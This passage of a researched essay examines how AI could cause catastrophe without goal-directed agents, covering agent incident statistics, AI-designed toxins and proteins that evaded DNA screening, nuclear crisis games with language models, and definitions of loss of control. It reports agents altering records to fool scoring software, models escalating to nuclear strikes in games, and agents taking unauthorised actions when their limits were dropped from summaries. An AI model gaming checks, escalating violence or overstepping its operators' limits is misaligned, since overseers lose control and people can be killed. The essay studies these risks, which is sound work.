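Keeping the agents apart would have prevented this incident, and the same remedy works against a cascade. It works best early, because by 11 July the agents had several other places to exchange messages, including some on the open internet, and closing the main board might only have moved them. They still depended on OpenAI for the computers that ran them, and most of the attack ended when their runs did. A group that could pay for its own computers, or steal enough of them, would not have had that weakness.

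### How far incidents can be trusted as evidence

For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the data-security company Cyera reviewed more than 7,200 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and verified 344 cases in which agents had harmed or endangered an organisation. In 188 of them, the agent did direct harm with no outside attacker. The counts by type of harm are less reliable because some of them conflict. Cyera gives 69 cases of deleted data and code in a chart but 65 in the text beside it, and gives both 10 and 19 as the number of cases of financial harm.

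The 188 cases average about six a month, which would be alarming among a thousand agents but remarkably few among a hundred million, and nobody knows how many were running. Most companies don't have to publish their failures, and several of the firms that collect them sell protection against them. Memorable cases also get more attention. Mandiant's report is mainly about attackers and how to resist them, but Pogorelec (2026), in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, took the headline from the one agent that nobody had attacked.

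Small losses are a poor guide to the chance of enormous ones. A loss of $5 billion is 100,000 times the accounting agent's bill. If losses ten times as large are ten times as rare, a $5 billion loss would be 100,000 times as rare as one the size of that bill. If they are thirty times as rare, it would be about 24 million times as rare. A few hundred small cases aren't enough to tell which ratio is closer to the truth, and the ratio may change as companies give agents control of more important systems.

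The absence of a catastrophe so far also proves little. If catastrophes struck at random once a year on average, a period as long as Cyera's would still pass without one about 6% of the time. The absence therefore makes a rate of one a year unlikely, but it is almost no evidence against a rate of one every twenty years.

The record is also biased toward failures that are easy to notice. A missing database or a $50,000 bill is hard to overlook, but an agent that hid its plans well would not appear in any list. The Hugging Face agents altered records to fool scoring software and seldom tried to deceive people. We should expect most listed incidents to be clumsy, unplanned failures whether or not any careful planners exist.

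## Dangerous outputs from systems that only answer questions

An AI that only answers questions can still do great harm if someone acts on its answers, even though it can't itself delete a database or attack another company, as the agents in those incidents did.

Suppose a tool-like system designs software and plans for power grids. A terrorist who wants to cause harm could ask it how to black out a continent. A utility could ask for cheaper control software and get a design that works well but also lets anyone with a laptop switch off the grid, a danger the utility didn't ask about and doesn't notice. A government could ask how to replace all its fossil-fuel power stations within a month and get a plan that can succeed only by cutting off hospitals for weeks. That plan would be harmful regardless of who wrote it or why.

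### Users who want to do harm

The organisers of a Swiss arms control conference invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which uses AI to look for new drugs, to talk about how people could misuse the technology. To prepare, the company had its software search for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. Within hours it generated 40,000, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). These included a known chemical weapon and new molecules that appeared to be even more toxic.

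The company made none of the molecules, and the toxicity of the new ones was only predicted. Anyone who wanted a weapon would still have had to make a molecule, test it and get it to the victims. Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi (2022), in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, still call the result a wake-up call, partly because companies that make chemicals to order faced few checks. They recommend that developers keep control of their models by offering them through an online interface, and they propose a hotline for reporting misuse. The software had no aims, so the exercise is good evidence that an AI doesn't need aims to produce a dangerous design.

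Biology has a similar gap between designing a weapon and making one. Researchers who want a protein often order the DNA that encodes it from specialist companies, which screen orders for known dangers. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used AI to redesign proteins of concern on a computer, and thousands of the altered versions passed the screening. The researchers worked with four DNA companies to repair the screening software, and *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary of the study, reports that it can now flag proteins altered in this way.

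The study tested the screening but did not test the proteins themselves. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University notes that the researchers did not consider whether anyone could build what the AI had designed. Turning a sequence into enough working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money, and some of the designs may be impossible to make. Krasnogor still wants action now, before AI makes those steps easier too. Nothing resisted the repair to the screening, but newer design tools may open other gaps that somebody has to find before an attacker does.

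Some AI designs work. By 2025, researchers had used a biological model to design a heavily modified virus from scratch, though it infects bacteria, not people. Many other designs fail when made, so laboratory testing is still necessary. The tools are often easy to get. In 2025, researchers judged that 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those (about 14% of all the best performers) were fully open source. In another survey, only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards.

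Chatbots might also help by guiding beginners through unfamiliar work. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of experts on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Early studies found that chatbots gave people little or no help with practical tasks. A later study, which used models without safeguards and harmless stand-in tasks, found that they helped substantially. Most of these studies were small, and better models soon made them out of date. In 2025 several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help beginners make weapons.

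Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn against relying on practical know-how as a barrier. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The case shows that a determined person can sometimes acquire the skills, but it doesn't show how many others have tried and failed.

A weapon that spreads from person to person matters more here than an explosive or a poison, which harms only the people it reaches directly. If each person with a new disease infected two others every five days, there would be more than a billion new infections in the thirtieth round, 150 days after the first case. People would probably change their behaviour long before then, which would slow the spread. But such a catastrophe could still be fast, and nobody would need to direct the disease once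 it was spreading.

In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked uses of its models that could have supported biological weapons, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026). "Could have" leaves open whether the users wanted a weapon and whether they would have managed to build one. The following month the British government announced a laboratory that will use AI to defend against biological threats, backed by up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

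### A useful design with a hidden danger

In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines a well-meaning user asking a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that fits in a garage. The design works, and the user puts the plans online so that everyone can have clean power. But the design is also easy to turn into a bomb. The user would have learned this by asking the model, but didn't ask. People eventually find out, and anyone can then build a thermonuclear weapon at home.

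No one can recall the plans once thousands of people have copies, so this mistake cannot be corrected even if nobody resists. Restricting an AI to actions that people can reverse would not help, since giving information is irreversible.

Wentworth compares such an AI to a table saw, which is safe only if the person using it is careful. Most people can see what a saw might do to a hand, but a powerful AI is most useful for problems too complicated for people, where they are least likely to know what to ask. Wentworth would rather have designers deal with the danger in advance, as they did with saws that stop when they touch skin. In the comments he gives another example, an aircraft with identical flap and landing-gear levers side by side. Pilots coming in to land kept pulling up the wheels by mistake until someone put a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever.

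One reader replied that people learn from accidents and have become better at handling dangerous technology over the centuries. Much depends on how fast they learn. If every dangerous design had a 1% chance of getting out unnoticed, the chance that at least one of 100 designs would get out is about 63%. If the chance started at 1% and halved with each new design, the chance of at least one getting out would never exceed 2%, however many designs there were. But people have to survive their early mistakes to learn from them, and a first mistake that let people make nuclear weapons at home would do enormous harm.

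Another reader objected that someone with a weapon design would still need to obtain the materials and hide what they were doing. A truck driver built a copy of the Hiroshima bomb as a hobby from public sources, yet amateurs are not setting off nuclear weapons. Much of this difficulty is absent from Wentworth's scenario by assumption, because a generator that anyone can build in a garage must use materials that anyone can get. The story is a good illustration of how a useful answer could be dangerous, but it is not evidence that such a design exists.

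A reader described one reason why a model that imitates human writing might not mention the bomb unless asked. Suppose 99 out of 100 inventors of such a generator noticed the danger and kept quiet, while the other one didn't notice and published the plans. The model would then imitate the one who published. The user could ask the model whether the plans are safe to share, but a user who can't follow its reasons has to take the answer on trust. Another suggestion is that the AI should discuss a design with the user, and release it only when it is confident that the user understands the consequences.

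Experts can be wrong even when they ask the right question. In 1954, the designers of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear bomb, expected a 6-megaton explosion but got 15 megatons, as Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?*. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation, and the number it killed is disputed.

In biology, a more ordinary version of the problem is the laboratory accident. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* points out that these accidents are frequent, though usually less harmful than deliberate misuse could be. AI allows more people to attempt ambitious experiments, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories that may work outside the usual safety rules. Most of these people intend no harm, so software that screens for bad intentions would miss them.

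### A plan that would be deadly whoever wrote it

Rob Bensinger makes a more sweeping claim in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. He argues that the danger comes from plans, whether or not an agent is involved. His example is a plan picked at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, weighted by length. All we know about the plan is that it would achieve something superhumanly ambitious, such as inventing fast-running computer copies of human brains. Bensinger thinks that pressing a button to carry it out would very probably kill everyone.

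His reasoning applies instrumental convergence to plans. A goal this hard requires knowledge and technology that could also be used for many other dangerous things. A plan is more likely to succeed if it involves gathering as many resources as possible and removing anyone who might interfere. People need food, water and air, all of which could be used for the plan instead, and they might interfere by building a rival AI. The plan could therefore be deadly even if nobody involved in writing it wished people harm.

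Thorstad's objection to the version about agents applies here too. Extra resources may make success more likely, but that doesn't mean most successful plans take everything. Weighting plans by length could also favour either side. Suppose each extra bit of text halves a plan's weight. If adding a step that seizes the world's farmland takes 20 bits, the longer plan has about a millionth of the weight of the same plan without that step. But instructions for keeping people safe also add length, and a short plan might leave them out.

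Nobody would find a working plan by picking at random. If one plan in 10³⁰ worked, a computer testing a billion plans a second would take about 30 trillion years to find one. A useful system has to search by predicting what each step would do and keeping the steps that bring the goal closer. Bensinger himself describes AI developers as building "powerful general search processes". Such a system has much of what makes something a goal-directed agent, even if it only prints the plan.

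A fixed list of steps can't change course when something blocks it. If a plan has 1,000 steps and each works 99% of the time, the whole plan works about once in 23,000 attempts. A reliable plan for a very ambitious goal would need to cover what to do when steps fail, or leave that to whoever carries it out. People carrying out the plan could stop, but machines that carried it out and adapted it as they went would form an agent, as the scripts do in Veedrac's paperclip story.

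Bensinger's button leaves those people out. A real project to copy human brains would probably need laboratories, factories and thousands of workers, and some of them would notice a step that poisoned the air. People could also insist on checking each part of the plan first, or on a proof that it would not kill everyone. These safeguards weaken as plans become harder to understand, especially when the harm comes from combining steps that each look innocent. They fail completely if software carries out every step as soon as an AI proposes it, which is already how many coding agents work.

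Bensinger also claims that AI developers are on course to build systems whose plans resemble random ones more than those of brilliant humans. A reader of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* objects that training favours simple solutions, so random sampling describes it poorly. Bensinger concedes in a footnote that neither comparison fits current systems well. He argues that people trust human plans because the plans are weak or because the people who make them share ordinary human feelings, and that neither might be true of powerful AI. That is a good reason to check an AI's plans before using them, but it does not show that most of them would be deadly.

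### Whether the user supplies the agency

If a murderer uses an AI to design a weapon, the murderer does the planning, and the two together have all three properties that Carlsmith worries about. A critic could therefore call this the old problem of misuse with a more powerful tool.

The critic is right that an agent is present, but it matters whether that agent is a person or an AI. Police, treaties and limits on access can stop a person, whereas an AI with dangerous goals of its own also poses a technical problem that nobody has fully solved. A person who directs AI systems has to send them instructions and obtain equipment, which leaves traces that investigators can look for, while an AI could do much of its planning internally. People also have limited time to direct AI systems. If 10,000 systems each needed one minute of guidance a day, the total would be 167 hours a day.

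That limit makes it harder for a person to direct a fast catastrophe, but it applies less to a weapon that needs no guidance after release. Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no goals of its own. Its makers spent years planning the attack.

Another argument for worrying about human users is that very capable tools might arrive years before very capable agents, so a murderer would not have to wait for an AI that can plan. That gap now looks short, because companies already give agents hours of work. A murderer could also give an agent much of the planning and supply only the goal.

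A human user could in principle cause irrecoverable harm. If one person used AI to take permanent control of everyone else, humanity would lose the power to choose its own future, even if most people survived. But human rulers grow old and quarrel with their allies, so keeping control permanently would probably require AI systems that could enforce it without relying on people. Those systems would be agents.

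The critic's point is weaker when the user means no harm. In Wentworth's story, the person who shares the generator wants clean power. Each later bomb-maker has a plan, but no one needs to plan the destruction of a whole society. One reader of *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* still calls it a story about misuse, and recommends that developers not make the model publicly downloadable and tightly limit what users can do with it. Those measures would stop some bomb-makers from asking for a bomb, but they wouldn't stop a trusted engineer from asking for a generator and publishing the answer.

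### An AI that explains but does not act

The Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues propose has one part that generates theories that could explain the available data and another that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Suppose it has two theories about a new drug. One is 90% likely to be right and implies a 1% chance of serious harm. The other is 10% likely to be right and implies a 50% chance. The system would report 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5.9%. If it used only the more likely theory, it would report 1% and leave out most of the risk.

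They propose several ways to keep goals from developing inside the system. The training target would not depend on interactions with the real world, so the system could not raise its score by influencing events. The system could also answer questions about an imaginary world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect. Otherwise, its prediction that a candidate will win an election might help that candidate win, so the system could appear accurate by making its own predictions come true.

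Bengio and colleagues expect the Scientist AI to become safer with more computing power, because its training problem has a single best solution and more computing brings the system closer to that solution. They contrast this with current models, some of which have become more prone to deception with more training. Their argument depends on developers setting the right training problem and on the safeguards against hidden goals working in practice. In 2025 the Scientist AI was only a research plan.

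The AI in those examples already has no goals of its own, so building AI without goals would not by itself stop the terrorist, warn the utility or improve the government's plan. Another proposed use of the Scientist AI, as a guardrail, comes closer to addressing such cases. It could estimate the chance that another AI's proposed action would cause harm and block the action if the chance is too high. A second copy could check the Scientist AI's own answers.

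This check would help most with the fusion generator, because it could test every design for harm, even if the user didn't think to ask. The designers would still have to choose which harms to test for, but a broad question, such as whether a design could help someone kill a million people, might be enough to catch the bomb. The check would help less against a terrorist with a private copy of the system, who could switch the check off.

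Bengio and colleagues concede that a user could ask the system how to reach a goal and then carry out its advice. If the goal were ambitious enough, an honest answer might be the sort of plan that Bensinger fears. Another honest answer could help prevent a catastrophe by revealing how many people the plan would kill, but only if somebody asked for it before the work began.

The guardrail also needs a limit on how much risk to accept per answer, and a limit that seems strict may be far too loose if the system gives a billion answers. If it allowed answers with up to a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a billion answers close to that limit would cause about 1,000 disasters on average. Keeping that average to 0.01 would require a limit of one in 100 billion.

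## Automated escalation to war

The nuclear states have already built their weapons, whereas someone with a dangerous design still has to build one. These states own about 12,000 warheads, most of them Russian or American. In 2022 the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a full-scale war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people. Most of them would starve over the following two years, as smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight and ruined harvests. The famine would be too slow to count as a fast catastrophe, but the war that caused it could be over in a day.

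In most cascades, all the damage comes from the cascading failures themselves. The trading programs of 2010 could only move prices, and the Iberian power plants could only disconnect. In a nuclear crisis, a few false signals could trigger the launch of weapons that governments had spent decades building, so the chain of events could be very short. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States and can't be recalled after launch. No one has the authority to halt a war between two nuclear states in the way that an exchange can halt trading.

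Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could contribute to nuclear war by amplifying people's blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information. In their account, people still make the decisions, but faster and less well.

### Critch's two flash wars

Critch imagines two countries that each build an AI system to monitor the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. In one version, each country sets its system to retaliate automatically against the enemy and all its allies. Country A's system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone. In the other version, teams of people watch the systems' output, and their governments have publicly ordered them to retaliate with everything if a system reports an attack. Country A's system also malfunctions in this version, and one of the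 teams believes it and starts a war that kills everyone.

Adding people changes little here because their orders leave them almost nothing to decide. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* traces both wars to the same process, the deterrence of major threats with major threats, which unfolds the same way whoever carries out the steps. Better detectors would make false alarms rarer, but a false alarm is deadly only because two distrustful countries have promised to destroy each other and have no agreed way to back down. Critch therefore treats "accident" and "structural risk" as compatible descriptions that suggest different remedies.

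In the second version, the team can disobey. If it would refuse to fire half the time, a false alarm would be half as likely to start a war. However, a government that admitted this would weaken its own threat. Retaliation deters best when nobody can stop it, which is also when a false alarm is most dangerous. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so it could retaliate even if an attack had killed its leaders. By most accounts, a crew in a bunker still had to approve the launch.

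A flash war might not need a malfunction. It could start if each government handed military decisions to an AI that tried to serve it, and each AI recommended threatening to attack at the slightest provocation because it wrongly predicted that the threat would keep the peace. An AI good enough to be trusted with weapons might foresee this danger and warn its government, but leaders might trust one that wasn't good enough because it had done well at other jobs. They couldn't check how well it handles nuclear wars, because it would have no record of handling them.

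### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise got into live warning computers, and screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of missiles, and concluded within about six minutes that the alarm was false.

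Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Relations were tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and ground radars could not yet have detected any missiles. He reported a false alarm because he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and because he did not trust the new system. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

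Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have doubted the warning too. His reasoning would also have failed in 1979, when the screens showed an attack of about the size officers expected. In that case, a separate source of evidence helped.

A machine could use separate sources too. Suppose satellites and radars each give one false alarm a year, lasting ten minutes. If their faults are independent, the two alarms will overlap about once in 26,000 years. But a fault in the computer that combines their reports could produce both alarms at once, as the exercise data might have done in 1979. A country that automated its retaliation would therefore depend heavily on its warning systems having no common fault like the one that crashed the computers of CrowdStrike's customers.

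### What survivorship does to the evidence

People held back in every nuclear false alarm on record, but a war that killed everyone would have left no record. Payne (2026) similarly argues in *AI Arms and Influence* that the taboo against using nuclear weapons, which has lasted about 80 years, may be more fragile than it looks because we have seen only crises that ended without nuclear use.

No false alarm has led to even a limited nuclear war, which is some evidence that false alarms seldom do. A nuclear war that killed 100 million people would still have left many people alive to record it, so survivorship bias doesn't make this evidence worthless. But the evidence is weak because there have been few serious alarms. If ten alarms had each had a 10% chance of starting such a war, there would still have been about a 35% chance that none of them did. Governments also keep many of these incidents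 secret, so outsiders don't know how many there have been or how close the worst one came to war.

### Language models in crisis games

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4, make decisions for invented nations. Their moves ranged from trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes, and another model described the consequences. All five escalated early, sometimes suddenly, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Peaceful moves were more common than violent or nuclear ones, which were rare, although most of the models made some.

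In a war game, the model that describes the consequences of the players' moves can cause escalation. If it describes a routine patrol as an attack, the players will respond to an attack that none of them ordered. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists this among five ways such games can mislead, and argues that nobody should base plans or policy on them without a safety case that others can audit. Matlin would instead use the games to find faults in AI advisers.

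*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a game about a military crisis. The experts, in 48 teams, advised the American president about a crowd of Chinese militia boats near a US carrier group and set rules for using a new AI weapon. The president then used the weapon regardless of their advice. It misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams had to plan a response.

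Three OpenAI models played the same game, each simulating whole teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for ten and GPT-4o for nine. All three were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon handle targeting. The simulated players behaved much the same whether the researchers described them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. When the researchers added the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on the Chinese boats.

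This comparison does not support a simple claim that machines are more warlike than people. It also cannot show whether a misfire would set off a spiral of escalation, because the game had only two moves and the first had no effect on the second.

Payne's games were much longer. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 crises, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Then each simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the stated intention. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The table shows how far each model escalated, as a share of its games.

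| Model | Nuclear signalling or above | Tactical strike or above | Strategic threat or above | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. The figure appears to count every action ranked at or above a tactical strike, including two that only threaten the enemy, so some of the games may have involved no nuclear strike. But nuclear threats rarely worked as deterrents. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

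The models reached all-out war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through a rule that Payne added to represent accidents. Whenever a side took a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with an action up to three steps higher, and the opponent could not tell that this was a mistake. In one game, GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and the rule turned them into an attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

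Small error rates add up quickly in a long crisis. If each nuclear-level action had a 10% chance of causing an accident, 20 such actions would produce at least one accident in about 88% of games. Accidents occurred in 86% of Payne's games.

### How prompts and scoring shape the results

Payne's scoring rewards escalation. The side that takes the more extreme action gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, but a concession would usually have lost it territory. The briefings also encourage escalation. All three cases of all-out war came from two scenarios. In one, players read that whoever struck first would probably survive. In the other, they read that defeat would destroy their nation's independence and that "all options must be considered".

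But the rules did not make war inevitable. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a scenario with no deadline, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. The same model became far more aggressive when there was a deadline.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found that the players' objectives could matter more than their weapons. In their game, AI players representing two nuclear powers in a border dispute set their own goals and described their moves freely. The players avoided war, even when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They started using nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

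If this result holds up, it supports the view that escalation comes from agents pursuing goals and is less likely among systems without goals. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also cannot tell whether their results differed from Payne's because they set no initial goals or because they offered no fixed list of moves.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models, in different languages, to advise a nuclear power in the last round of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. Launching guaranteed victory, and the prompt didn't mention civilians or ethics. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 93% of English runs but only 17% of Japanese ones. Five other models recommended it in most runs in every language. Because launching was the winning move, these rates are better evidence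 of how readily the models sacrifice lives in a game than of how they would advise a government whose enemy could strike back.

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models in a game about a dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt emphasised coercion, while emphasising norms reduced escalation.

In the largest of these tests, models chose nuclear use much less often. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models, covering nuclear crises and questions such as arms control. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, although they chose nuclear threats in 8–22% of answers. When the researchers asked a model the same crisis question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. Models also chose a nuclear threat or strike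 more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%).

Part of the gap between 2% and 95% arises because one study counted answers and the other counted whole games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47% of such games would include one. The rest probably comes from the scoring, the pressure in the briefings and the way one escalation provokes another.

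Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models'. In War on the Rocks, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie object that Payne's study shows little about nuclear conflict under human control, which is still the likely kind. All nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and no state is known to let a language model launch them. The simulations are more relevant to AI advisers. An adviser whose answer changes when someone repeats the question could do harm even if a person always makes the final decision.

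### Whether a war begun by malfunction has an agent

Critch's automatic war is closer to a disaster without agents than any of these games, because the players in the games predict their opponents and try to deceive them. Between the malfunction and the launch in Critch's story, a detector sends a wrong result to a launcher, and both follow fixed rules. That part of the story meets even the strict requirement that nothing involved has a goal.

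In a flash war, where automated systems escalate a false alarm into war, everyone has goals but nobody aims at the disaster. Governments built the system in order to survive, and there is no unified planner, since each side would have prevented the war if it had known the alarm was false. Still, people had chosen the targets and written the launch orders years before. A flash war is therefore good evidence that a catastrophe can happen without anyone intending it at the time, but poor evidence that one could happen without any planning.

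The same preparation weakens the argument that only an agent that models its opponents can keep defeating them. Engineers expect an enemy to attack a retaliation system, so they bury its cables and add backups. The finished system could be very hard to stop during the half hour that matters, even though it doesn't model its opponents. Afterwards, nothing would prevent survivors from rebuilding. Critch assumes in his story that no one survives, whereas Xia estimates that more than a billion people would. Whether humanity could recover would depend on how much the survivors had left to rebuild with.

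### What the United States and China have said about human control

According to the White House, Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in November 2024.

Critch's second flash war would arguably meet that standard, because people receive the false warning and carry out the retaliation. To prevent that war, an agreement would also have to give those people a separate source of evidence, enough time to check it, and permission not to retaliate.

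## Whether such disasters count as misalignment, accident or loss of control

Laws and research programmes that deal with loss of control to AI depend on what "control" means, as does a promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control. Some definitions of loss of control cover any system that people can no longer steer. Others cover only systems that resist people, so they exclude any catastrophe without a goal-directed agent. The choice of definition can affect who has to prepare for such a disaster, report it and pay for it.

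### Official definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews research on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. It defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more such systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition required that there be "no clear path to regaining control", according to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025). If engineers could stop a group of AI agents only by switching off every data centre in Europe for a month, they would have a clear but extremely costly path, so the case fits the new wording better than the old.

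Neither wording mentions goals. But the 2026 chapter on loss of control covers only "active" scenarios, in which AI systems undermine control, and it lists abilities they would need, such as evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans. It excludes passive scenarios, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their oversight stops working. The requirement for a planning agent therefore comes from the choice of scenarios, not the definition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda whose lead writers include Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, keeps the older phrase about having no clear path. It includes both passive and active scenarios, and both accidental and intentional losses of control.

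The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which Georgetown University's research centre CSET describes as voluntary, helps developers of general-purpose AI comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Code names possible causes, such as deception and power-seeking, but a model that nobody could shut down because of an ordinary software fault would also fit, even if people later regained control.

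California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, uses "loss of control" without defining it. Developers of frontier models, which are general models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, must report any loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control" of its developer or user, which suggests that the model does something to escape. The reporting rule doesn't repeat that phrase.

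Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, quote two more definitions of loss of control. A bill from the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal lists seven kinds of behaviour, including subverting a shutdown, behaving contrary to instructions and behaving "in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". Read literally, the item about instructions would cover a chatbot that answers in English when told to answer in French. The research organisation RAND uses the term when "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI" and the consequences are unintended and potentially catastrophic.

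| Definition | One system or many? | Must the AI be autonomous, or intend to escape? | Must control be hard to regain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | One or more | Not in the definition, but the chapter covers only AI that undermines control | Yes |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | One or many | No | Yes |
| European Commission's Code | One model | No | No |
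| California Legislature's SB 53 | One frontier model | Unclear | No, but somebody must be hurt |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | One system | No | No |
| RAND | One AI | Autonomous, but intent is not necessary | No |

Four of the six refer to a single model or system, so they don't easily cover cascades. In the unplanned blackout, each utility could direct, modify or shut down its own program, but nobody could stop the programs' effect on one another.

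Engineers in other industries use "loss of control" without supposing that anything wants to escape. The idea of an opponent comes from the debate about AI. Stix and colleagues found that the phrase can mean a car turning away from its driver's intended path, a nuclear chain reaction that ends in an explosion, as at Chernobyl, or a space station that nobody can steer after debris hits it.

### Definitions from researchers

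Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of loss of control by severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt). A deviation does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. On this scale, both invented blackouts are bounded, and so is a nuclear war that kills five billion people but leaves others alive.

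They also allow that the cause could be either misalignment or a "pure malfunction", in which a system fails without pursuing a wrong goal. Pure malfunctions might still occur even if researchers solved alignment completely, because it is hard to guarantee that a system will never break. A society that had given AI enough access to cause a catastrophe would therefore remain in danger.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control in terms of people's goals rather than the AI's behaviour. Under this definition, people are in control if they can set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A farmer who has a good harvest but can't cook, for example, can't achieve the goal of feeding himself. People can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it, because disrupting their ability to achieve their goals is enough.

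On this account, staying in control has four requirements. People must be able to choose and revise their goals. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. They need enough power, reach and time to deal with obstacles. And the parts of their organisation must pursue compatible goals. In Critch's automatic war, sensing fails first, and then nobody has time to act.

This definition helps identify which part of a system failed, but it is very broad. A drought that stops a farmer from achieving a reasonable goal would also count. Chin and colleagues accept that people have long been losing control in this sense. But if every large disaster is a loss of control, applying the term to an AI disaster adds little information.

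*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a much narrower test for loss of control. It occurs only if an agent takes an action that its operator didn't authorise, the action changes something outside the agent, and no safeguard stops it. Planning a forbidden action doesn't count, nor does an attempt that the system blocks.

Researchers tested five language models on legitimate tasks in a simulated workplace. An agent sorting a mailbox, for example, might have no authority to delete messages. Agents on long tasks often replace their full history with a summary to save space, and the researchers made some summaries leave out the limits on what the agent could do. When the limits were missing and a forbidden action was available, the agents took it in 55% of runs, even though they could have finished the task without it. The rate was 62% in ten further kinds of work. It fell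 to zero when the researchers put the limits back and changed nothing else. In another comparison, agents broke the limits in 87% of runs when the summaries left them out and in none when the summaries kept them.

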